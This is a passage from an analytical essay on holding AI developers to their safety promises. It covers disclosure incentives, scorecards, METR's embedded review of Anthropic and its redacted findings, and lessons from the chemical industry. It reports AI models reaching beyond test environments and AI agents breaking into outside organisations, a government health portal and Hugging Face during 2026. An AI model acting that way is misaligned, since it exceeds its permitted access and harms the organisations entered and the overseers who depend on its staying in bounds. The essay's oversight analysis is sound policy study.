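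Even a modest drawback to publishing is enough to keep some companies from disclosing their scores. If publishing is as bad for a company as losing 15 points, a company with a score of 50 will still publish, because customers would otherwise assume it scored 30. But a company with a score of 30 would gain only 10 points by publishing, so it stays silent, as does the company with 10, and customers can't tell them apart. For AI developers the drawbacks may be considerable, because an outsider needs time and access to verify a result, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen might be useful to somebody dangerous.

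The process also stops if customers don't notice that a company hasn't disclosed its score. In the example, if customers kept assuming that every silent company scored 50, they would see only the two best scores. Dranove and Jin report that restaurants usually did not disclose their hygiene reports until regulation required it, and that highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones say nothing. Patients may keep believing that their hospital is above average.

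In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied disclosure in a laboratory game. One player had private information and could reveal or withhold it, and another had to guess what it was. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many guessers were not suspicious enough when they received no information, unless they got repeated feedback. The players who withheld the most tended to expect lenient guesses, and on average their expectations were accurate.

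The finding about feedback is discouraging for AI safety because customers of AI companies rarely find out what a silent company was hiding. Someone who repeatedly gets bad meals from restaurants that hide their hygiene grades may learn to be suspicious, but AI customers have little chance to learn this.

A company may also have an innocent reason for not publishing a test result. The test may not exist yet, or the company may think its models are too weak to need it. AI safety covers several different risks, so a company can publish an excellent result on cyberattacks and leave out a poor one on biology. A customer who doesn't know which tests to expect won't notice the omission.

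### When honesty costs more than silence

If people punish those who disclose bad news, they may hear less of it. Suppose a company discovers that it released a model without one of its promised tests because a fault had disabled the test. If it announces this, it expects to lose 300. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that outsiders find out and it loses 1,000, so its expected loss is 100. The company therefore says nothing. If it disclosed the fault anyway, it would expect to lose 200 more than a rival that hid the same fault.

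The company would confess if the chance of discovery were above 30%, or if people kept the punishment for a voluntarily confessed breach below 100. But a company that expects leniency has less reason to prevent the fault. The best response is probably to punish confessed breaches, but to punish concealed ones much more severely.

This penalty can extend beyond the company that discloses a risk. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, where even those with less harmful brands were reluctant to discuss long-term harm because it would put people off smoking altogether. An AI company might similarly hesitate to describe a dangerous ability if the news would frighten customers away from the whole industry. A company with good results may also withhold them because publishing this year would make it awkward to publish nothing next year, when the results might be worse.

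The most damaging way a company can respond to a disclosure requirement is to avoid looking for problems. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work showing that when information is costly to gather, having to disclose it can lead sellers to gather less, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish the findings. An AI developer that expects trouble from every bad result can likewise run fewer or easier tests. It will then have no bad results to disclose, and its customers may take that as evidence that its product is safe.

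Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed that their models reached beyond their test environments. A customer who switched to a developer that had disclosed nothing might get a safer supplier or one that hadn't checked for the problem.

A company that discloses safety incidents can look worse than rivals that hide theirs. The usual remedy is to require all developers to report the same kinds of incidents in the same form, so that customers can compare companies and no company looks like the only one with a problem. This works only if rivals obey the rules, and a company with an embarrassing incident would still prefer to hide it, so someone has to check for unreported incidents. The rules also have to specify which tests to run, because otherwise companies can comply by testing less and finding fewer problems to report.

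Mandatory disclosure can distort behavior in other ways. Dranove and Jin describe hospital report cards that encouraged doctors to avoid the sickest patients, which improved the published figures without improving care. They also cite a theoretical argument that sellers who must disclose one aspect of quality may invest in that aspect and neglect the rest. If every AI developer had to publish its results on one cyberattack test, developers might work to improve those results and neglect the risk of biological weapons.

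### Free media and opposition parties

Political leaders don't volunteer bad news either, and researchers on audience costs have asked who tells the public. Journalists and political opponents are the obvious candidates. In *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (2010), Potter and Baum argued that audience cost theory implicitly requires a free press, because without one the public can't reliably learn whether a leader's foreign policy succeeded.

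In Slantchev's model, political opponents do little to help citizens judge a policy. In a democracy, they can criticise without risk and want to win office, so they criticise good and bad policies alike, and citizens learn nothing from the criticism. In a repressive state, they praise every policy, which is equally uninformative.

The opposition tells the truth only if the leader would suppress criticism of a good policy but not of a bad one. Slantchev finds that this requires the harm a leader suffers from repressing critics to fall within a fairly narrow range, which he associates with regimes between democracy and autocracy. The same logic applies to companies. An AI company that accuses a competitor of skipping its tests would be easier to believe if it faced a penalty for making a false accusation.

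Independent reporting works differently because the source isn't seeking office. Slantchev gives an example in which the press may expose a bad policy. If the press is unlikely to expose it, a leader the public distrusts continues the policy about 12% of the time, and a leader the public trusts always continues it. If the press is almost certain to expose it, leaders continue it between roughly 0% and 5% of the time, however much the public trusts them. These percentages come from the model's assumptions, not from real governments, but they suggest that accurate reporting matters more than a sceptical public.

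They also complicate the earlier conclusion that companies with the best reputations have the most to lose from a broken promise. A trusted company does have more to lose once people believe it broke its word, but they will need stronger evidence to believe that than they would for a less trusted company, and the company may count on that.

Potter and Baum looked for these effects in military disputes between 1965 and 1999 (*In democracies an effective media and opposition are both needed*, 2014). They measured opposition by the effective number of parties in a country's parliament, and access to the media by the number of televisions per 1,000 people. They judged the credibility of a country's threats by how often the other side responded to a dispute with military action of its own, since a side that believed the threat should have been more likely to give way.

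In countries with many parties, the other side responded less often as television ownership rose. Television made no such difference in countries with few parties, and the number of parties made no detectable difference where few people had televisions. Potter and Baum conclude that an opposition and the media are each of little use without the other, because the opposition exposes a leader's mistakes and the media tell the public about them.

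This seems to contradict Slantchev's model, in which a democratic opposition isn't believable. The difference may be that the opposition in the model can only support or criticise a policy, whereas a real opponent can produce a leaked memo that journalists can check. When there are more parties, more people also have a reason to look for such a memo. Still, the evidence is indirect. For example, television ownership tends to rise with wealth, and a country may decline to fight back for many reasons besides believing a threat.

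If Potter and Baum are right, a free press can't hold AI companies to their promises unless somebody gives it evidence. Most people in rich countries can easily read about an AI company's misconduct, but a journalist who has only the company's own safety report can do little more than repeat it. Rival companies have a reason to find out more, but they usually can't see one another's test records and may not want to be asked for their own.

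## Who checks on the public's behalf

Most of what the public knows about safety work inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. To check this information, the public depends on intermediaries, people or organisations that examine conduct on its behalf. These include researchers who score published documents, evaluators who work inside the companies, employees who disclose what they know, and organisations that discover an AI agent in their systems. They differ in how much they see, how much they can publish, and how much the company controls them.

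### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz asked why the US Congress seemed to neglect its duty to supervise federal agencies. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work for violations, for example by reading documents and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, then waits for complaints.

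McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress preferred fire alarms for sensible reasons and had not neglected oversight. A patrol spends much of its time on agencies that have done nothing wrong, and it can still miss the violations that hurt someone. With fire alarms, the people who were hurt do most of the monitoring and pay for it themselves. Legislators can concentrate on complaints that voters care about and take credit for dealing with them.

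This works well when the injured person knows about the injury. If an agency wrongly refuses a farmer a subsidy, she will notice and write to her representative. But when an AI company skips a promised test, nobody outside the company is hurt that day, so nobody outside has a reason to complain. An employee has to raise the alarm, or a patrol has to discover that the test was skipped. An organisation that an AI agent breaks into is more like the farmer, since it has its own records and a strong reason to check them.

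### Scoring what companies publish

The easiest check to run uses only published documents, because it needs nobody's permission. Wang and colleagues used this method to study the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each using the wording of the original text. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three questions about cybersecurity, detecting insider threats, and limiting which staff can access the weights. They then searched for documents that each of the 16 signatories had itself released by 31 December 2024. A company scored 1 on a question if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

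The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclose, not what they do. A company that scored zero on model weights may have left them unprotected. Or it may protect them well but believe that describing its defences would help thieves, or it may hardly develop models of its own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge all this, and recommend tailoring future commitments to what each company does.

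The high scores need the same caution. Wang and colleagues did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis, partly because they thought it fairer to let companies control their own scores through what they publish. As a result, evidence of misconduct, such as Fortune's 2024 story about compute for OpenAI's superalignment team, can't lower a score. If a company publishes a convincing page about its red-teaming, it gets the same score whether the testers worked for six weeks or an afternoon.

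A scorecard of this kind can therefore show that a company failed to publish something it promised to publish, but it hardly helps with promises about work inside the company. The condition for a self-enforcing promise depends on the difference between *d*₁, the chance that the audience condemns a company that broke its promise, and *d*₀, the chance that it condemns a company that kept it. A score based on the company's own documents may be much the same whether the company broke or kept a promise about its internal work.

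The AI Safety Index relies more on judgement. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a campaign group that has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition, using 37 indicators in six categories. They worked mostly from public policies, research and company disclosures, and the institute sent each company a survey.

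Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and failed, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

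All three companies that failed did not answer the survey, and neither did Alibaba. Perhaps companies with little to show prefer not to answer. But reviewers probably also give less credit to companies they know less about, so it is hard to tell how much of a failing grade is due to poor safety and how much to missing survey answers.

The choice of reviewers also matters. Axios notes that the panel included several prominent researchers and advocates who share the institute's concerns, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies whose model weights anyone can download, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. A reader who is less worried about catastrophe might weigh the same evidence differently, though neither point makes the grades wrong. The finding about pause commitments depends less on the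 reviewers' outlook, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

An index that records such changes can make it more embarrassing for a company to rewrite its promises, but the index's ranking may weaken that effect. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause, and it still ranked first in July because the reviewers rated its competitors even lower. A customer who looks only at the ranking will see that Anthropic is the best of the nine companies and may never learn that it dropped the pledge.

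The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. He cited as evidence that more than half of them took part, whereas at first they had shown little or no interest. Companies seem to care how they look in the index, but answering a survey is much easier than delaying a model.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access inside a company as the company's own staff. Developers have only recently begun to allow this. METR, the nonprofit that compared early safety frameworks, had previously worked with several developers less formally. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said it had helped to pilot "informal" evaluations before release, but did not yet have formal arrangements with companies or commitments from them about access.

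METR later began to assess whole companies rather than single models. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans for regular assessments of the risk that developers would lose control of their systems. This is close to a police patrol, since METR would inspect on a schedule without waiting for something to go wrong.

METR also began to review the risk reports that Anthropic publishes about itself. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section of Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey results were weak evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, coarse questions and framing.

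Much of the evidence behind the February report was private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and the staff survey, of which Anthropic published only a summary. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but it did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

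Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company in a 12 September 2026 essay calling on the industry to slow down, and named METR as a suitable choice. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord, which has a looser requirement to work with an external auditor.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started. The company said it could not publish everything because some information relevant to safety was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators would see that information and give the public their evidence and conclusions.

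Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can challenge these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

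METR is the only evaluator with such extensive access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. A statement that "an independent evaluator" has examined Anthropic could therefore mean very different things depending on the evaluator's tier.

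OpenAI had made less visible progress by then. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, OpenAI had promised to introduce its own version. Reuters reported the same week that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. Press attention may have helped, or the two sides may have been about to agree anyway.

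### How independent is an invited inspector?

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, but METR has less independence and power than a bank regulator. A bank can't choose its regulator or tell it to leave, and the regulator can order changes. Anthropic invited METR, which can only report what it finds.

METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its risk assessments, so its funding is less of a problem than one might expect, although it acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (credit for running their models). But METR's most valuable work depends on access, which gives it a reason to avoid antagonising the companies that grant it. The best evidence against this worry is that METR publicly criticised Anthropic's report in May and received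 much more access in the autumn. That criticism was fairly mild and concerned one section of the report, though, and nobody yet knows how a company would respond to an embedded evaluator that accused it of breaking a promise.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents, and would like Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as exactly the oversight that people had been asking for.

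Krell is probably right that six people will miss a lot, but a patrol can deter breaches without seeing everything. Suppose METR's team can examine a random 30% of the work in which a company might break a promise, and recognises 80% of the breaches it sees, so that it catches 24% of all breaches. With the figures used earlier (a gain of 100 from breaking the promise, a punishment of 1,000, and an audience that acts half the time), this adds 120 to the expected loss from breaking the promise. That is more than the company would gain, so it keeps the promise.

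The result depends heavily on the terms of access. If the company could remove half of the findings before publication, the expected loss would fall to 60 and the company would break the promise. If it could choose which 30% the evaluators saw, it could steer them away from the breach. The rights to publish and to choose what to examine may therefore matter as much as the size of the team. METR seems aware of this. The day before Anthropic's announcement, it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and be open about any redactions or limits on access.

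### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

On 5 November 2026, METR published its most detailed study of Anthropic, which examined how much Anthropic's use of its own AI was speeding up the development of more capable models. That speed affects how quickly the risks grow. METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, said the study had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it.

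Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes much of the published report. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, records of what staff had contributed, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 important staff members. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

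METR found that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was also about double the earlier rate, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

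In informal polls, staff estimated that Anthropic's latest model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate real progress.

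Access changed the result. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. A scorecard based on published documents could not have settled the question.

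But the public can't check most of METR's reasoning. The terms of this study let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR submitted about 100 pages, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR commented that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

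McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

The argument about risk is serious. If Anthropic has found a way to double its pace, publishing the method could help every competitor do the same. But a company would also want to keep such a method secret for commercial reasons, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. Outsiders who can't see the redacted passages can't tell which reason applied to each one.

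One remedy is to let somebody else read the full version without publishing it. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena it. A second evaluator with the same access could also report whether it agreed with METR, which would give the public some corroboration without revealing the method. A second opinion would be particularly useful here because METR's staff disagreed about some of the findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

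The embedded arrangement limits redaction more strictly, which should help. But in its October announcement, Anthropic gave compute and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive, and this is the kind of evidence METR needed in November. How much the public learns from the new arrangement will depend on whether Anthropic places such information in the "narrowly defined" categories.

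### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

METR published a second document on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it compared the report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by then.

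In the public version, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version than in the public one. Its central estimate was just under a twofold speedup, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

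METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Overall, it concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

Someone reading the public statement in August would have thought Anthropic was further from a factor of two than its own staff believed, and only somebody who had read both versions could have pointed this out. The statement wasn't false, since 1.97 and Anthropic's central estimate were both below two, and METR didn't accuse the company of breaking a promise. But the case is the strongest evidence so far that inside access gives the public something it couldn't get from the company's own publications.

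It also shows how little an evaluator can do about a disagreement. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the official review. She wrote that, on her reading of the November report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic decides whether to accept that conclusion. McCandlish, who is also the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against the policy. The promise names a specific act but sets a loose deadline.

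### Who disclosed the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several companies got into, or tried to get into, other people's computer systems. These incidents are a good test of fire alarms because each had an identifiable victim who might have raised one. Except for the Australian case, the dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack and from news reports by Fortune, Anadolu Agency, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India.

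| Incident | When it happened | How it came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during security tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Up to about four months |
| An AI company's agent entered Australia's Medicare portal | June | The Australian government learned of it in September | About three months |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July | Three days |
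| OpenAI's agents probed US government websites | Summer | OpenAI disclosed it by 25 September | Uncertain |
| An OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | OpenAI disclosed it by 25 September | Five days at most |

Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the attack and raised the alarm quickly. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. METR, an outside evaluator, helped to explain the incident in an independent investigation published on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. This division of labour is sensible because a victim can see that somebody broke in but usually can't see what the agents were doing on the attacker's side or why.

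The alarm worked less well elsewhere. Anthropic itself announced the breaches at the three organisations, and the earliest dated back to April. The organisations may not have noticed the breaches, or may have kept quiet to avoid worrying their customers. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in early September.

These delays are hard to interpret because they combine the time a company took to notice an incident with the time it then took to report it. Suppose two companies each announce a break-in 100 days after it happened. One discovered it on day 95 and spent five days confirming the facts, while the other knew on day 5 and said nothing for 95 days. The first has poor monitoring and the second concealed the break-in, but the public sees the same delay. A company that wants credit for candour should therefore publish both the date of the incident and the date it was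 discovered.

It also matters whom a company tells. A government whose health portal has been entered needs to know immediately so it can check whether anyone's records are affected, even if the public announcement has to wait. The Australian government couldn't make that check during the three months between June and September.

### Employees and reporters

Employees are the most likely people to report a skipped test, because they may be the only ones who know. Suppose 20 employees know that a company broke its promise, and each has an independent 2% chance of telling somebody outside. The chance that at least one does is about 33%, which is enough to deter the breach in the earlier example, provided the audience believes the employee. If only five people know, the chance falls to about 10%, which isn't enough. A company can therefore make a leak less likely by telling fewer staff.

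People's chances of speaking up are rarely independent, because the same contract or fear can silence everyone. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company released former employees from the terms. But until then, people who left had a strong financial reason to stay quiet, whether or not OpenAI would have carried out the threat.

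The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce such agreements against people who raise concerns about risk, and to create an anonymous way to raise those concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. This is a particular problem for voluntary commitments, since breaking one is often legal. Some newer laws protect AI employees more broadly.

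Departing staff can also be wrong or bitter, or know only their own part of the company. Jan Leike's complaint that his team struggled to get compute was informed, but it didn't measure the shortfall. Fortune's half a dozen sources made the story much stronger, because several people with different grievances are less likely to make the same mistake. Readers still couldn't inspect the compute records, and OpenAI didn't have to produce them.

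Journalists add this kind of corroboration and bring the story to the public. But they depend on what sources are willing to tell them and what readers will find interesting. A break-in by hundreds of AI agents makes a better story than a company cutting a test from six weeks to two, although the shortened test may be the clearer breach of a promise.

An embedded evaluator could make it easier for employees to raise concerns, because they can talk to one without leaking information. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on AI risks, according to UA.News. An engineer who would never call a reporter might mention a skipped test to someone from METR who works in the same building. She is more likely to do so if her manager isn't in the room, so METR's request for private interviews could be one of its most useful.

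## How companies are punished for broken promises

An evaluator, reporter or whistleblower can reveal that an AI company broke a safety promise, but the company loses nothing until somebody withholds something it needs, such as money, labour or a contract. AI companies have been making safety promises for only a few years, but chemical companies have done so for longer, and economists have measured some of the results.

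### The chemical industry's promise

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, set up Responsible Care, a programme that required every member to adopt codes on pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. Nash, who compared such codes across American trade associations, writes that the codes emerge in industries that citizens and government consider untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking in self-control.

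The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to verify it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, and one of its directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also restricts the penalties that competitors may impose on one another.

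King and Lenox checked whether members kept the promise by using the toxic emissions reports that factories must send to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate.

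Companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, perhaps because they had the most to gain from looking respectable. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but this finding is less secure. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that accounts for differences between companies that don't change over time. With that method, the estimate depends only on companies that joined or left during the period. It is safer to conclude that joining did not make companies improve any faster.

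The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. It improved faster after 1990 than before, but the programme's members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outsiders' attention towards companies that hadn't joined. If so, making the promise relieved members of pressure whether or not they kept it.

Later studies suggest that membership increased pollution but reduced accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership cut accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A second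 method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

One possible reason for the contrast is that an explosion is conspicuous and wrecks the company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm other people, few of whom notice. A skipped safety test at an AI company is more like routine emissions than an explosion.

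### Did audits help?

In 2005 Responsible Care began requiring its members to be certified by outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants, some owned by members and some not, between 1996 and 2010 and found no detectable effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no detectable effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. These studies may have missed a small effect, but they suggest that certification did not greatly reduce emissions or accidents.

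Andrew King is more optimistic. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, he writes that the industry responded to his study with Lenox by introducing outside verification and a system for disciplining companies, and that these changes seem to have helped. But the research he cites appeared in 2005, so it can provide little evidence about certification that became compulsory that year.

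The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade group, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits. Since 2017, members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2% while the number of facilities reporting them has risen by 14%, so emissions per reporting facility have fallen by about a tenth. Without comparable figures for non-members, we can't tell how much of that fall is due to the audits.

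These results are compatible with the earlier arithmetic, in which even a mediocre auditor was enough to make a company keep its promise. That calculation was for an auditor who looked for the breach itself and an audience that acted on the findings half the time. An auditor who instead checks whether a company follows a list of management practices can certify one that pollutes as much as before. And if customers never read the certificate, a company loses little by failing the audit.

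The American nuclear industry's safety association had a regulator to act on its findings. King and Lenox report that the association twice passed its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, whose study of the association they cite, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. There were also few nuclear operators, and regulation limited competition between them, whereas the few leading AI developers compete fiercely.

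### One company's accident, every company's reputation

Chemical companies had a financial reason to care about one another's safety. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they measured how far the share prices of other companies with chemical operations differed from their expected levels over the next five days. Their sample contained 735 companies.

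Before Bhopal, an accident reduced the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3% on average. After Bhopal, the loss rose to about 1.1%, and once Responsible Care began, it became negligible. Accidents explain only 1% to 2% of the variation in share prices, so these averages would be of little use for predicting the effect of any one accident. The company that had the accident lost about 1.4% on average over the whole period.

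Outsiders can't easily tell a careful company from a careless one, so an accident at one plant makes them think worse of all similar plants, and regulators may respond with rules for the whole industry. Barnett and King call an industry's reputation a kind of commons, like a fishery, because every company depends on it and any of them can damage it.

A shared reputation weakens each company's reason to be careful. As a rough illustration, suppose the losses above apply to ten companies, each worth 1,000. An accident costs the company responsible 14 and each of the other nine 11, so the industry loses 113. If preventing the accident would cost 30, the company saves 16 by letting it happen, because its competitors bear the other 99. It also hardly falls behind them, because they lose almost as much as it does. A careful company can spend the 30 and still lose 11 whenever another company has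 an accident.

Together, the ten companies would pay 30 to avoid losing 113, so they have a strong reason to agree on common rules and press the careless ones to obey. But they can also protect their shared reputation by reassuring people. Responsible Care ran thousands of plant tours and spent millions of dollars on advertising to do this. Barnett and King found that the programme reduced the harm to the industry from accidents at members' plants, and they think this was probably because of better communication.

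Responsible Care therefore seems to have reduced the financial damage from accidents without making members cut their pollution any faster. If Finger and Gamper-Rabindran are right, members did have fewer accidents, so investors may have had good reason to worry less. A less favourable interpretation is that the collective promise protected members from public anger.

AI companies may well share a reputation too. In November 2026, two-thirds of American voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports. The question was about the technology and did not distinguish companies that had kept their promises from those that hadn't. A break-in by OpenAI's agents could therefore hurt Anthropic, or vice versa, which helps explain why competitors sign joint commitments. This shared risk is also a reason to ask whether an accord changes the companies' conduct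 or mainly calms the public.

### What each audience can withhold

The people who can punish an AI company differ in what they know and how easily they can act together.

| Audience | What it can withhold | What it usually knows | How easily it can act together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Subscriptions and attention | What reaches the news | With difficulty, because there are millions of them and each matters little |
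| Employees | Their work, and their skills if they join a rival | A lot about their own team's work | Fairly easily, because they share an employer and internal chat channels |
| Investors | New money, and support for the managers | Finances, and whatever the company tells them | Easily for a few large ones, but a breach may make them richer |
| Business and government partners | Contracts, computing power, insurance | Whatever the contract entitles them to see | Often they needn't, because one large partner matters by itself |

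### Customers

In February 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, mainly over OpenAI's ties to the Trump administration. At the end of that month OpenAI agreed to supply the Defense Department, which had just clashed with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models. TechCrunch, citing the research company Sensor Tower, reported that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day. Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart.

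Many customers can leave a company quickly when the story is simple and a substitute is free to download. But a one-day jump in uninstalls doesn't measure how many paying subscribers left or stayed away, and these customers were objecting to a policy rather than a broken safety promise. Only days earlier, the company they switched to had dropped its unilateral pledge to pause.

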